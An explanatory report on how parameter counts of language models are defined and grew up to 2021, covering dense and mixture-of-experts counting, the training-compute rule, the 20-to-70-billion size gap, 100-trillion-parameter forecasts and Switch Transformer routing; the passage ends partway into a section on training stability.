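# Parameter Counts in Language Models Since the Trillion-Parameter Models of 2021

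## What does a parameter count measure?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one and repeats. It can write essays and computer code and answer questions this way. The program uses a neural network, which turns the text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in that series, mostly the ones the network multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network predicts real text well.

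The number of parameters became the usual measure of a model's size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. The largest models were then growing roughly tenfold each year, and in 2021 they passed a trillion parameters. Whether they kept growing after that depends partly on which parameters one counts.

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens for training, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

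### Where the parameters sit

Almost all the models in this report are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's width, written *d* below. The starting list comes from the embedding matrix, a large table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The list then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward part then works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some models reuse the embedding matrix for this step, and others store a second matrix.

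Kaplan and colleagues worked out how many parameters this takes. A matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns holds *d*² numbers. Attention needs four of those per layer. The feed-forward part has two matrices, one that expands the list (by custom to four times its length) and one that shrinks it back, which makes 4*d*² each and 8*d*² together. So a layer holds 12*d*² parameters and the whole stack holds

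N ≈ 12 × layers × *d*²

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. The embedding matrix, which covers a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, adds 0.62 billion, and a table of token positions adds 0.03 billion. The total of 174.6 billion matches the figure in the appendix where Brown and colleagues calculate training compute. They round it to 175 billion elsewhere. Two thirds of the parameters in the layers are in the feed-forward parts.

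A deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one can have the same parameter count, but this difference in shape has little effect on prediction error. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the prediction error of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Counts are also easy to get. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* that anyone who knows a model's architecture can usually work out its parameter count, even if the developer never states it, whereas estimating training compute takes more guesswork.

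Researchers disagree about whether to count embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because doing so gave cleaner trends. The later DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla model counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The choice changes GPT-3's total by less than half a percent, but it can greatly change the total for a small model. In the experimental networks of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), vocabulary matrices make up 15% to 67% of all parameters.

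### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, also called a sparse model, uses only some of them for each token. It replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few experts. Such a model therefore has both total parameters, which are all the parameters it stores, and active parameters, which are the ones it uses to process one token.

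To illustrate the difference, suppose a network has a width of 100, ten layers and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and uses one embedding matrix for both input and output. The dense version has one feed-forward part per layer. The sparse version replaces it with eight experts of the same size, and the router picks two of them for each token.

| Part | Dense | Sparse, total | Sparse, active |
|---|---|---|---|
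| Embeddings | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Attention | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Feed-forward | 800,000 | 6,400,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Routers | none | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Sum | 1,700,000 | 7,308,000 | 2,508,000 |

The sparse network has more than four times as many total parameters as the dense one, but about one and a half times as many active parameters. Doubling the number of experts to sixteen while still picking two raises the total to 13.7 million. The active count rises only from 2.508 million to 2.516 million, because the routers are the only active part that grows. Adding more experts can raise the total much further. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports experiments on a family of small models that ranges from 81.8 million to 764.6 million total parameters, with 81.8 million active in every model.

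The active count includes attention and the other shared parts, which run for every token, as *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) explains. A token therefore uses a larger share of the parameters than of the experts. In the invented network, each token uses two of the eight experts, or 25%, but 34% of the parameters.

The same sharing explains why Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has fewer than the 56 billion parameters its name suggests. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active. The eight experts in each layer share one attention part, which the model stores only once. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), uses a much smaller share of its parameters for each token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 116.8 billion total parameters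 and 5.1 billion active. About 98% of the total is in the feed-forward experts, and each token goes to 4 of 128 experts.

Developers differ on which parameters they count as active. OpenAI includes the matrix that produces the final scores but leaves out the one that supplies each token's starting list of numbers. That is reasonable, since looking up one row of a table takes almost no arithmetic. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) includes both. Counting both would raise the active count of the smaller of OpenAI's two models from 3.6 to about 4.2 billion. That difference is minor next to a twentyfold gap between total and active counts, but it is a reason not to read much into the second digit of an active count.

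### From parameters to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A short rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training.

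The six is the number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Training then works backwards from the error, making two calculations. The first is how the error would change if the parameter changed, which determines which way to shift the parameter. The second is how the error would change if the numbers from the layer below changed, which is needed to correct that layer's parameters. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the prediction, so the backward pass adds four operations to the original two.

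For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues use the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³ operations. They also give this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about ten years to complete.

N has to be the active count because inactive parameters add no arithmetic. If the invented sparse network trained on 100 million tokens, the rule would give 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Using the total count instead would give 4.4 × 10¹⁵, nearly three times too much. In 2020, Brown and colleagues accounted for this in their table of training compute, which has a column for the fraction of parameters active on each token. The fraction is one half for Google's T5 models because half of each model reads the input and the other half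 writes the output, so each token passes through only one half.

The rule is still an approximation because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other inside attention, which grows with the length of the text. Brown and colleagues estimated that this work was usually under 10% of the total for the models they analysed. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it is less than 2% for GPT-3, which read at most 2,048 tokens at once. The omission would no longer be small for very long texts. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* also cautions that a dense model and a sparse model with equal active parameter counts do not necessarily use equal compute.

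Regulators nonetheless rely on the same arithmetic. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the product of the two numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times what GPT-3 took. When a developer doesn't disclose the token count, regulators can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds*, written by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service, describes this as one of two methods. OpenAI, for instance, says only that its gpt-oss models trained on "trillions of tokens", but it discloses that the larger one took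 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

### Orders of magnitude and doubling times

Model sizes range so widely that researchers tend to describe their growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, a factor of 1,400 or a little over three OOMs.

A growth rate in OOMs a year converts to a doubling time. A doubling is 0.301 OOMs, because 10 to the power 0.301 is 2, so at *g* OOMs a year, size doubles every 0.301/*g* years, or about 3.6/*g* months. At 0.9 OOMs a year, it doubles about every 4 months. Three doublings a year multiply size by 8, which is close to the 7.9 given by 10 to the power 0.9. At one OOM a year, or tenfold growth, size doubles every 3.6 months.

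Published growth rates and doubling times do not always match this conversion exactly. Villalobos and colleagues list 0.9 OOMs a year with a doubling time of 4.2 months, where the conversion gives 4.0, and 0.1 OOMs a year with 39.1 months, where it gives 36. Rounding in the growth rates would explain both differences. Rounding matters most for slow growth, since a rate that rounds to 0.1 could mean a doubling time anywhere from two to six years.

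OOMs are also convenient because they add when the quantities multiply. If parameters and training tokens each grow by half an OOM, compute grows by one OOM.

### What the count leaves out

A model's parameter count doesn't measure how much text it learned from. All eight versions of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same training compute for two DeepMind models, 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, although Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. Their compute is similar because Chinchilla trained on 1.34 trillion tokens and Gopher on only 325 billion. Token counts don't measure the amount of distinct text either, because they include repeats. GPT-3 went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times, but through less than half of its filtered web pages.

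A parameter count also doesn't determine how much computation and memory a model needs to run. Jiang and colleagues explain that a sparse model's arithmetic per token depends on its active parameter count, while its memory depends on the total, because every expert must be loaded in case the router picks it. Mixtral therefore needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model but roughly the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter one, plus some overhead for routing. Memory also depends on the precision at which each parameter is stored. OpenAI stores the expert parameters of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits each, so the whole model takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on one 80 GB chip. At the more usual 16 bits, it would need about 218 GiB. The computation needed for an answer also grows with the answer's length. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller gpt-oss model writes more than 20,000 tokens on average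 for each problem of AIME, a mathematics competition.

Capability is the hardest thing to infer from a parameter count. Size does matter, and scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute, describe how much. But in OpenAI's own tests of its two gpt-oss models, the larger model did not always score higher. With tools and at the highest reasoning effort, the model with 20.9 billion total parameters scored 98.7% on AIME 2025, while gpt-oss-120b, with 116.8 billion, scored 97.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that rely more on knowledge, the larger model led by 80.1% to 71.5% without tools. Changing only the effort setting made a bigger difference than either gap, raising gpt-oss-120b's score on AIME 2024 without tools from 56.3% to 95.8%.

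Training compute is a somewhat better guide to capability than parameter count, since it depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Erben and colleagues call it the best available proxy for capability before a model is released. But they think the relationship is weakening, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute and because newer models gain much of their ability from the computation they do while answering. They advise regulators to use training compute to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time, not to track a fixed level of ability over the years.

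## How fast did parameter counts grow up to 2021, and what did people expect next?

In June 2018 OpenAI released its first GPT model, which had 117 million parameters. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Between those two releases, five other models held the size record for dense language models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Multiple of the previous record |
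|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4.4 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17.2 billion | 1.6 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.2 |

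The developers disclosed all these counts, which are total parameters. Word2Vec, an older system with around 10 billion parameters in 2014, would not fit this order, but Villalobos and colleagues treat it as an outlier because it is little more than an embedding matrix.

Growth came in bursts. T5 and Turing-NLG together only doubled the record in five months, and then GPT-3 multiplied it by ten in three. The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on the end date. The record grew about 20-fold a year from GPT-1 to Turing-NLG, but about 45-fold a year if the period extends three months further to GPT-3. The next big step in dense models came only in October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced a 530-billion-parameter model in Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. It was three times the size of GPT-3 and came 17 months later, which brings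 the average since GPT-1 down to about 12-fold a year. By then, two sparse models, Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0, had passed a trillion total parameters.

### One line or two clusters

A growth rate calculated from only two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021) collected data on 139 systems and found that the doubling time for language models had dropped from about a year and a half to between four and eight months, with the change happening somewhere between 2016 and 2018.

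Villalobos and colleagues used a larger dataset of 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. Each model had at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, a record result on a relevant task, or an important use, such as in a search engine. If a paper presented several model sizes, they included only the largest. They fitted straight lines to model size, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), over time.

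| Models | Number | Growth in OOMs a year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018, all | 109 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion | 102 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion | 27 | 0 | 0.00 |

R² is the share of the variation in size that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The second row shows the fast growth people usually have in mind, nearly eightfold a year. But even there the line leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained, because after 2018 the models form two clusters, one below 20 billion parameters and one above 70 billion, with almost nothing in between. As the last two rows show, the smaller models grew by about half an OOM a year, while the larger ones had no trend.

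A trend line through two groups of models can rise faster than either group grew. Suppose a developer releases one model a year for four years, with 100 million, 316 million, 1 billion and 3.16 billion parameters, which is growth of half an OOM a year. A second developer releases a 200-billion-parameter model in the third year and another of the same size in the fourth. A single line fitted to all six models rises by 0.86 OOMs a year, faster than either developer's models grew, because the large models appear only in the last two years and raise that end of the line.

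The real data have the same shape. All the models above 70 billion parameters date from GPT-3 or later, and they make up about a fifth of the models since 2018. For this cluster, the paper gives a slope of zero, with a range from −0.4 to 0.2 OOMs a year, while the web summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives −0.1. The fit is too poor for this difference to mean anything. The language models in the cluster seem to shrink over time only because they include Switch and GShard, two early sparse models with very high total parameter counts. Without those two, the trend for language models is flat. By the paper's count, only 12 of the 27 models are language models, so the zero in the table also reflects other kinds of system.

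The split by size is not fully reliable either. Sorting models by size before fitting a line tends to flatten the line, because no model in the lower group can exceed 20 billion parameters and none in the upper group can fall below 70 billion. Villalobos and colleagues also warn of overfitting, and the upper group covers only about two years. Still, growth in the lower group was five times as fast as before 2018, so the acceleration was real. There is much less evidence that the very largest models were still growing nearly tenfold per year after GPT-3.

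The speed-up also came mostly from language models. Before 2018, models in all of the paper's categories grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. Afterwards, language models and the mixed category "other" grew fastest, vision models grew at a moderate pace, and the growth of game-playing systems slowed.

### The gap between 20 and 70 billion

Derek Jones first noticed the gap in model sizes between the clusters, and Villalobos and colleagues tested whether it could be due to chance. They assumed that model sizes follow one exponential trend with random scatter, and estimated both the trend and the scatter from the data. They then drew 238 random sizes for the real publication dates and measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. After repeating this 10,000 times, they estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000.

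That number is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten thousand runs are too few to measure such a small probability by counting, so the researchers presumably extrapolated from the simulated distribution. The test also assumes one steady trend since the 1950s, which the paper's own regressions contradict, and the researchers ran it on a gap that someone had already spotted. When they repeated the test by category, the probability was 2% for language models and 23% for the mixed category, so there was probably something to explain, but only for language models.

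Some models did fall within the gap but are missing from the dataset. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model did not meet the dataset's criteria, and Google's 62-billion-parameter model, a much smaller version of PaLM, was left out because the dataset keeps only the largest model from each paper. The gap also narrowed from a full order of magnitude at first to just over half of one by 2022, once the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX had appeared at its edges.

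Jones's own explanation for the gap was that at about 50 billion parameters it becomes cheaper to use a specially built supercomputer than to rent ordinary cloud hardware. That doesn't fit the record well, because developers of models on both sides of the gap mostly used chips that anyone could rent. Unequal access to computing power doesn't explain the gap well either, because the big companies also trained plenty of small models, and it remains unclear why they would have skipped medium-sized ones.

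Memory is a more plausible cause. Training takes much more memory than storing the parameters, so one chip of the time could train a model of only 1 or 2 billion parameters, and a single machine with 8 or 16 chips could train one of about 20 billion. Beyond that, engineers had to split the model across machines, which meant rewriting much of the code and coping with slower connections. That work was needed however far the model exceeded 20 billion parameters, so teams had little reason to go only slightly above it. The threshold exists, but the practitioners whom Villalobos and colleagues asked didn't describe it as a major factor in their decisions.

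A similar limit applies to running a model, since a single chip could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective that releases its models openly, gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta also wanted to widen access, but it released OPT-175B, which needs 16 chips to run.

The researchers found most support for a simpler explanation, competition with GPT-3. GPT-3 was about ten times as large as the largest earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text had to build something at least as big or find a better method. Teams with other aims, such as a model for Arabic or a new training technique, could build smaller models. The sizes of later models fit this explanation quite well. OPT has 175 billion parameters, the research project BigScience was training a model with 176 billion, and Jurassic-1, from the Israeli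 company AI21 Labs, has 178 billion. One objection is that Word2Vec was also a tenfold jump, but no gap in model sizes followed it. The researchers answer that GPT-3's jump was different because it raised the cost of training so much and came just as scaling laws suggested that larger models would reliably perform better.

If they are right, the big models of 2021 were large because GPT-3 was large. That would explain why the cluster showed no growth, and it gives little reason to expect parameter counts to keep growing tenfold each year.

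### Forecasts of 100 trillion parameters

The paper on the gap appeared only in July 2022. Most forecasts had come earlier, and they mostly extended a single steep curve.

Linley Gwennap, principal analyst at the chip-research firm Linley Group, gave some of the highest growth rates. In October 2020 his firm estimated that model size was growing 20-fold a year, according to AIwire's *AI Demands Are Fueling Hardware Acceleration* (2020). By April 2021 he put the rate for language models at 40-fold a year, as both the engineering institution IET and a blogger at the chip-software company Cadence, McLellan (2021), in *Linley*, reported. According to the IET post, image models only doubled in size each year.

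Gwennap's two figures are close to the rates calculated from the record series, which are 20-fold if the series ends at Turing-NLG and 45-fold if it ends at GPT-3, so the doubling may owe a lot to one exceptional model, GPT-3. McLellan (2022), in *Linley*, reported that in April 2022 Gwennap still thought language models seemed to be growing 40-fold a year, with the largest at up to 10 trillion parameters. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because growth of 40-fold a year from GPT-3 would already have brought the largest model to about 200 trillion parameters. Some of the numbers in circulation were also wrong. For example, McLellan put Switch at 40 trillion parameters, 25 times its real total.

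Others expected slower growth that still led to enormous models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a keynote on 12 April 2021 (Rev, *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12*, 2021). One slide plotted models from ELMo, a 94-million-parameter model of early 2018, up to GPT-3, and projected "100 trillion parameters models by 2023" (NVIDIA, *GTC21 Jensen Huang keynote*, 2021). Getting there from GPT-3 by the middle of 2023 would take growth of 0.9 OOMs a year, the same rate as the single line through both clusters. Hugging Face's *Large Language Models* (2021) likewise described tenfold yearly growth as something like a new Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But it was much less enthusiastic, warning of diminishing returns and rising costs and recommending building practical, efficient models.

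The figure of 100 trillion was soon linked to GPT-4. In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced hardware that could support models with 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) that such hardware was needed because models had grown 1,000-fold in two years. He also told Wired, in Will Knight's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (2021), that he had talked to OpenAI and that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters but would not be ready for several years. Nobody had yet trained a model of that size, and the same article reports that Cerebras had tested its system only with made-up parameters.

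Feldman's remark was second-hand, about a model that didn't yet exist, and he had hardware to sell. The writer Alberto Romero turned it into an article in September 2021, and later described his part in spreading it in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. His headline dropped the "about" from Feldman's "about 100 trillion", and "several years" became "a few years". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number at an online meetup soon afterwards, but the claim kept spreading. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, pictures of a tiny GPT-3 next to a gigantic GPT-4 went viral, and two of the posts alone had 5 million views.

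The denial and the rumour appeared in the same article. Analytics India Magazine's *We Might See A 100T Language Model In 2022* reviewed the releases of 2021 and called a 100-trillion-parameter model "not too far-fetched", though it said cost would be a serious obstacle. It also reported Altman as saying that GPT-4 would be no bigger than GPT-3 but would use more compute. Reaching 100 trillion parameters within the year would have required a 57-fold increase from Wu Dao 2.0's total of 1.75 trillion.

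### Parameters and synapses

Part of the appeal of 100 trillion parameters was that 100 trillion is also a common estimate of the number of synapses in a human brain. A synapse is a connection between two nerve cells, and its strength changes with learning, a little like a parameter in training. Cerebras (2021) called parameters "synapse equivalents", put the largest existing systems at 1% of brain scale, and advertised its own product as the first brain-scale solution.

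Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more careful forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and used model size as one step in the calculation.

Her central estimate of the brain's computation was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. To allow for the state of network design in 2020, she assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶. She then estimated how many parameters such a network would have. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per run, and between 0.1 and 10 runs a second would match human speeds of speech and reaction. Each parameter therefore accounts for between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP a second, so the network needs between 10¹³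 and 10¹⁷ parameters.

That range covers a factor of 10,000. Cotra leaned towards the smaller sizes because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data, which gives developers a reason to economise. She settled on a distribution centred on about 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion parameters, slightly below her figure for the brain's synapses. Size then entered the cost of training:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

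Here F is the number of operations the model performs per second when it works at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. The constants K and α determine how training experience grows with model size. H, the "horizon length", is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Cotra thought H could be anything from one second to several years, so her median estimate for training compute ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The horizon length therefore affected the estimate far more than the exact parameter count did.

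Cotra was estimating the size such a system would need, and she did not predict that developers would reach it by extending the record series. But readers could easily use her number to project a date. Three hundred trillion parameters is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. Growing from GPT-3 at 0.9 OOMs a year, models would reach that size around the start of 2024. At the lower cluster's 0.5 OOMs a year, they would reach it in late 2026, and at the upper cluster's zero growth they would never reach it.

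The report was widely read in AI safety. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, it probably had a major influence on researchers' views, even though it was long and still a draft. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, popularised the method in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, describing it as asking what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. He wrote on Cold Takes that he expected models of a "size" comparable to the brain "in the coming decade or so", a much looser date than 2022 or 2023.

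### Early doubts

Microsoft's October 2021 post announcing Megatron-Turing NLG included a chart of exponentially growing model sizes and described the benefits of scaling as having "seemingly no end in sight". But in the discussion *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that a line through the earlier models on the chart would have passed well above the new one, and called this a noticeable slowdown.

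Another commenter objected that GPT-3 was the outlier. It was the fastest and largest jump on the chart, so a line that included it would be too steep, and without it the new model looked roughly on trend. The pandemic might also have delayed work. The reply was that the line was too steep even without GPT-3, and that the new model fell further below it than any other model.

The dates and sizes support the reply. If parameter counts had kept growing at the rate seen from ELMo in February 2018 to Turing-NLG in February 2020, they would have reached about 1.3 trillion by October 2021. Starting from GPT-1 instead gives about 2.5 trillion. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, well short of both. Switch and Wu Dao 2.0 fall between the two projections, but only if one counts all the parameters of a sparse model. One participant raised that point, arguing that parameters "mean something" in the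 new dense model as compared to Wu Dao.

The commenters had less success explaining the slowdown. One blamed computing prices, which used to fall tenfold every four years and now took 10 to 16 years to fall that much. Another replied that this change had begun six to eight years earlier, before the chart's first data point, so it should have caused a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden drop after 2020. Large companies also still seemed willing to pay for bigger models.

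Lohn and Musser (2022) also worried about cost. In January 2022 they argued in *AI and Compute* that the growth in training compute could not last long. That July, Villalobos and colleagues described a hardware limit. Training a dense model with a trillion parameters took about 3,000 chips, and Summit, then the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer, had fewer than 28,000. A dense model with more than 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of the number in the 100-trillion forecasts, would therefore probably need larger machines, several supercomputers working together, or slower kinds of memory.

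By November 2022 Gwennap had changed his mind too. McLellan (2022) reported in *Linley Keynote Fall 2022* that Gwennap now thought the largest trained models had not really grown in the past year. Training a model like GPT-3 would take more than a month on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips, which are newer than the ones OpenAI had used. A cluster of that size cost around $25 million, and Gwennap now expected models to grow further only when better hardware arrived.

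## What were the trillion-parameter models of 2021?

The cost and memory limits that Gwennap and Villalobos's team described in 2022 apply to dense models, but the models that passed a trillion parameters in 2021 were all sparse. Google published the first in January 2021, and two Chinese developers announced larger ones later that year. A Chinese supercomputing project reached a much higher parameter count in 2022.

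| System | Developer | Date | Total parameters | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Paper, code and the model itself |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | May or June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Announcement and training software |
| M6-10T | Alibaba | October 2021 | 10 trillion | Paper |
| BaGuaLu | Tsinghua University | 2022 | up to 174 trillion | Papers on the training system |

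In December 2021, Google also announced GLaM, another sparse model with over a trillion parameters. Switch is the best documented of these models, and its paper explains most of what readers need to know about the others.

### How Switch Transformer routes a token

*Switch Transformers* (2021) describes a family of sparse models that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer built at Google. In a dense model, size and arithmetic per token grow together, and the researchers wanted to separate the two. They hypothesized that more parameters improve a model even if the arithmetic per token stays the same.

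The researchers started from Google's T5, which has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. In training, they removed 15% of the tokens from each passage and had the model fill the gaps. To make T5 sparse, they gave some of its layers a router and a set of experts.

The router is a small matrix with one row for each expert. When a token arrives as a list of numbers *x*, the router multiplies the list by the matrix and gets one score per expert, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

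*p*ᵢ = exp(*h*ᵢ) / (exp(*h*₁) + exp(*h*₂) + … + exp(*h*ₙ))

Suppose a layer has three experts, and a token gets the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A Switch layer sends the token only to the expert with the highest probability, and multiplies that expert's output by the probability:

*y* = *p*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*x*)

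Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of the chosen expert, which in this case counts at 0.66 of its full strength.

The router couldn't learn without that multiplication. A tiny change in the router's matrix usually doesn't change which expert is chosen, so the choice alone doesn't indicate which way to adjust the matrix. The factor of 0.66, however, changes smoothly with the matrix. If the expert's output helped the prediction, training can raise the factor, which makes the router more likely to pick the same expert for similar tokens.

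Shazeer and other researchers used a layer of this kind in a language model in 2017. They believed that a router had to send each token to at least two experts because it would need to compare them to learn. Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough, which means less arithmetic, less traffic between chips and simpler code.

### Full experts and dropped tokens

The experts sit on different chips, usually one expert per processor core. Google's chips, called TPUs, need to know the size of every table of numbers in advance, so each expert has a fixed number of slots for tokens:

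expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With a capacity factor of 1, there are exactly as many slots as tokens, but the experts don't receive equal numbers of tokens. Once an expert's slots are full, any more tokens sent to it skip it, and their lists of numbers go on to the next layer without its contribution. Fedus and colleagues call these dropped tokens, though the model doesn't lose them.

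Here is an invented batch of six tokens for three experts. The capacity factor is 1, so each expert has two slots. The first token has the scores from the example above.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1 |
| models | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2 |
| need | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| far | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| more | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 3 |
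| memory | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | |

Four tokens are assigned to expert 1, which has room for two. It processes the first two, "Bigger" and "need", while "far" and "memory" skip it. Experts 2 and 3 each have an empty slot, which the chip pads with zeros. Raising the capacity factor to 1.5 would give each expert three slots, and only "memory" would skip expert 1. A factor of 2 would make room for every token but leave half of the twelve slots empty, wasting memory and computation.

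Fedus and colleagues found that their models typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens. They also tried sending the overflow to each token's second-choice expert, which they expected to help, but found no benefit. They suspect that once the network has learned to associate a token with one expert, sending it to another can make the result worse.

Keeping the number of dropped tokens low takes some pressure on the router. Fedus and colleagues add a penalty to the prediction error for each Switch layer:

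balancing loss = α × N × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ)

N is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of tokens whose top choice is expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives to that expert across the batch. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. "Switch Transformers" tested values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the model's learning to predict text.

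In the example, the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the bottom row of the table gives the average probabilities:

0.01 × 3 × (0.667 × 0.46 + 0.167 × 0.29 + 0.167 × 0.25) = 0.0119

With tokens and probabilities spread evenly, the loss would be 0.0100. The formula needs *f* to show which experts have too many tokens, and it needs *P* because probabilities change smoothly as training adjusts the router, while token counts don't. Since the two are multiplied, training pushes down hardest on the probability of the busiest expert, here four times as hard for expert 1 as for either of the others. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the other experts gain what expert 1 loses. Expert 1's lead in probability is smallest for the tokens "need" and "memory", so they would probably move first. If each went to its second most probable expert, every expert would have two tokens.

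### Keeping the training stable

Sparse models can be hard to train because the router's choices are abrupt. Developers like low-precision numbers because they save time and memory, but the lower precision makes training even harder, since softmax uses exponentials, which can magnify small rounding errors.

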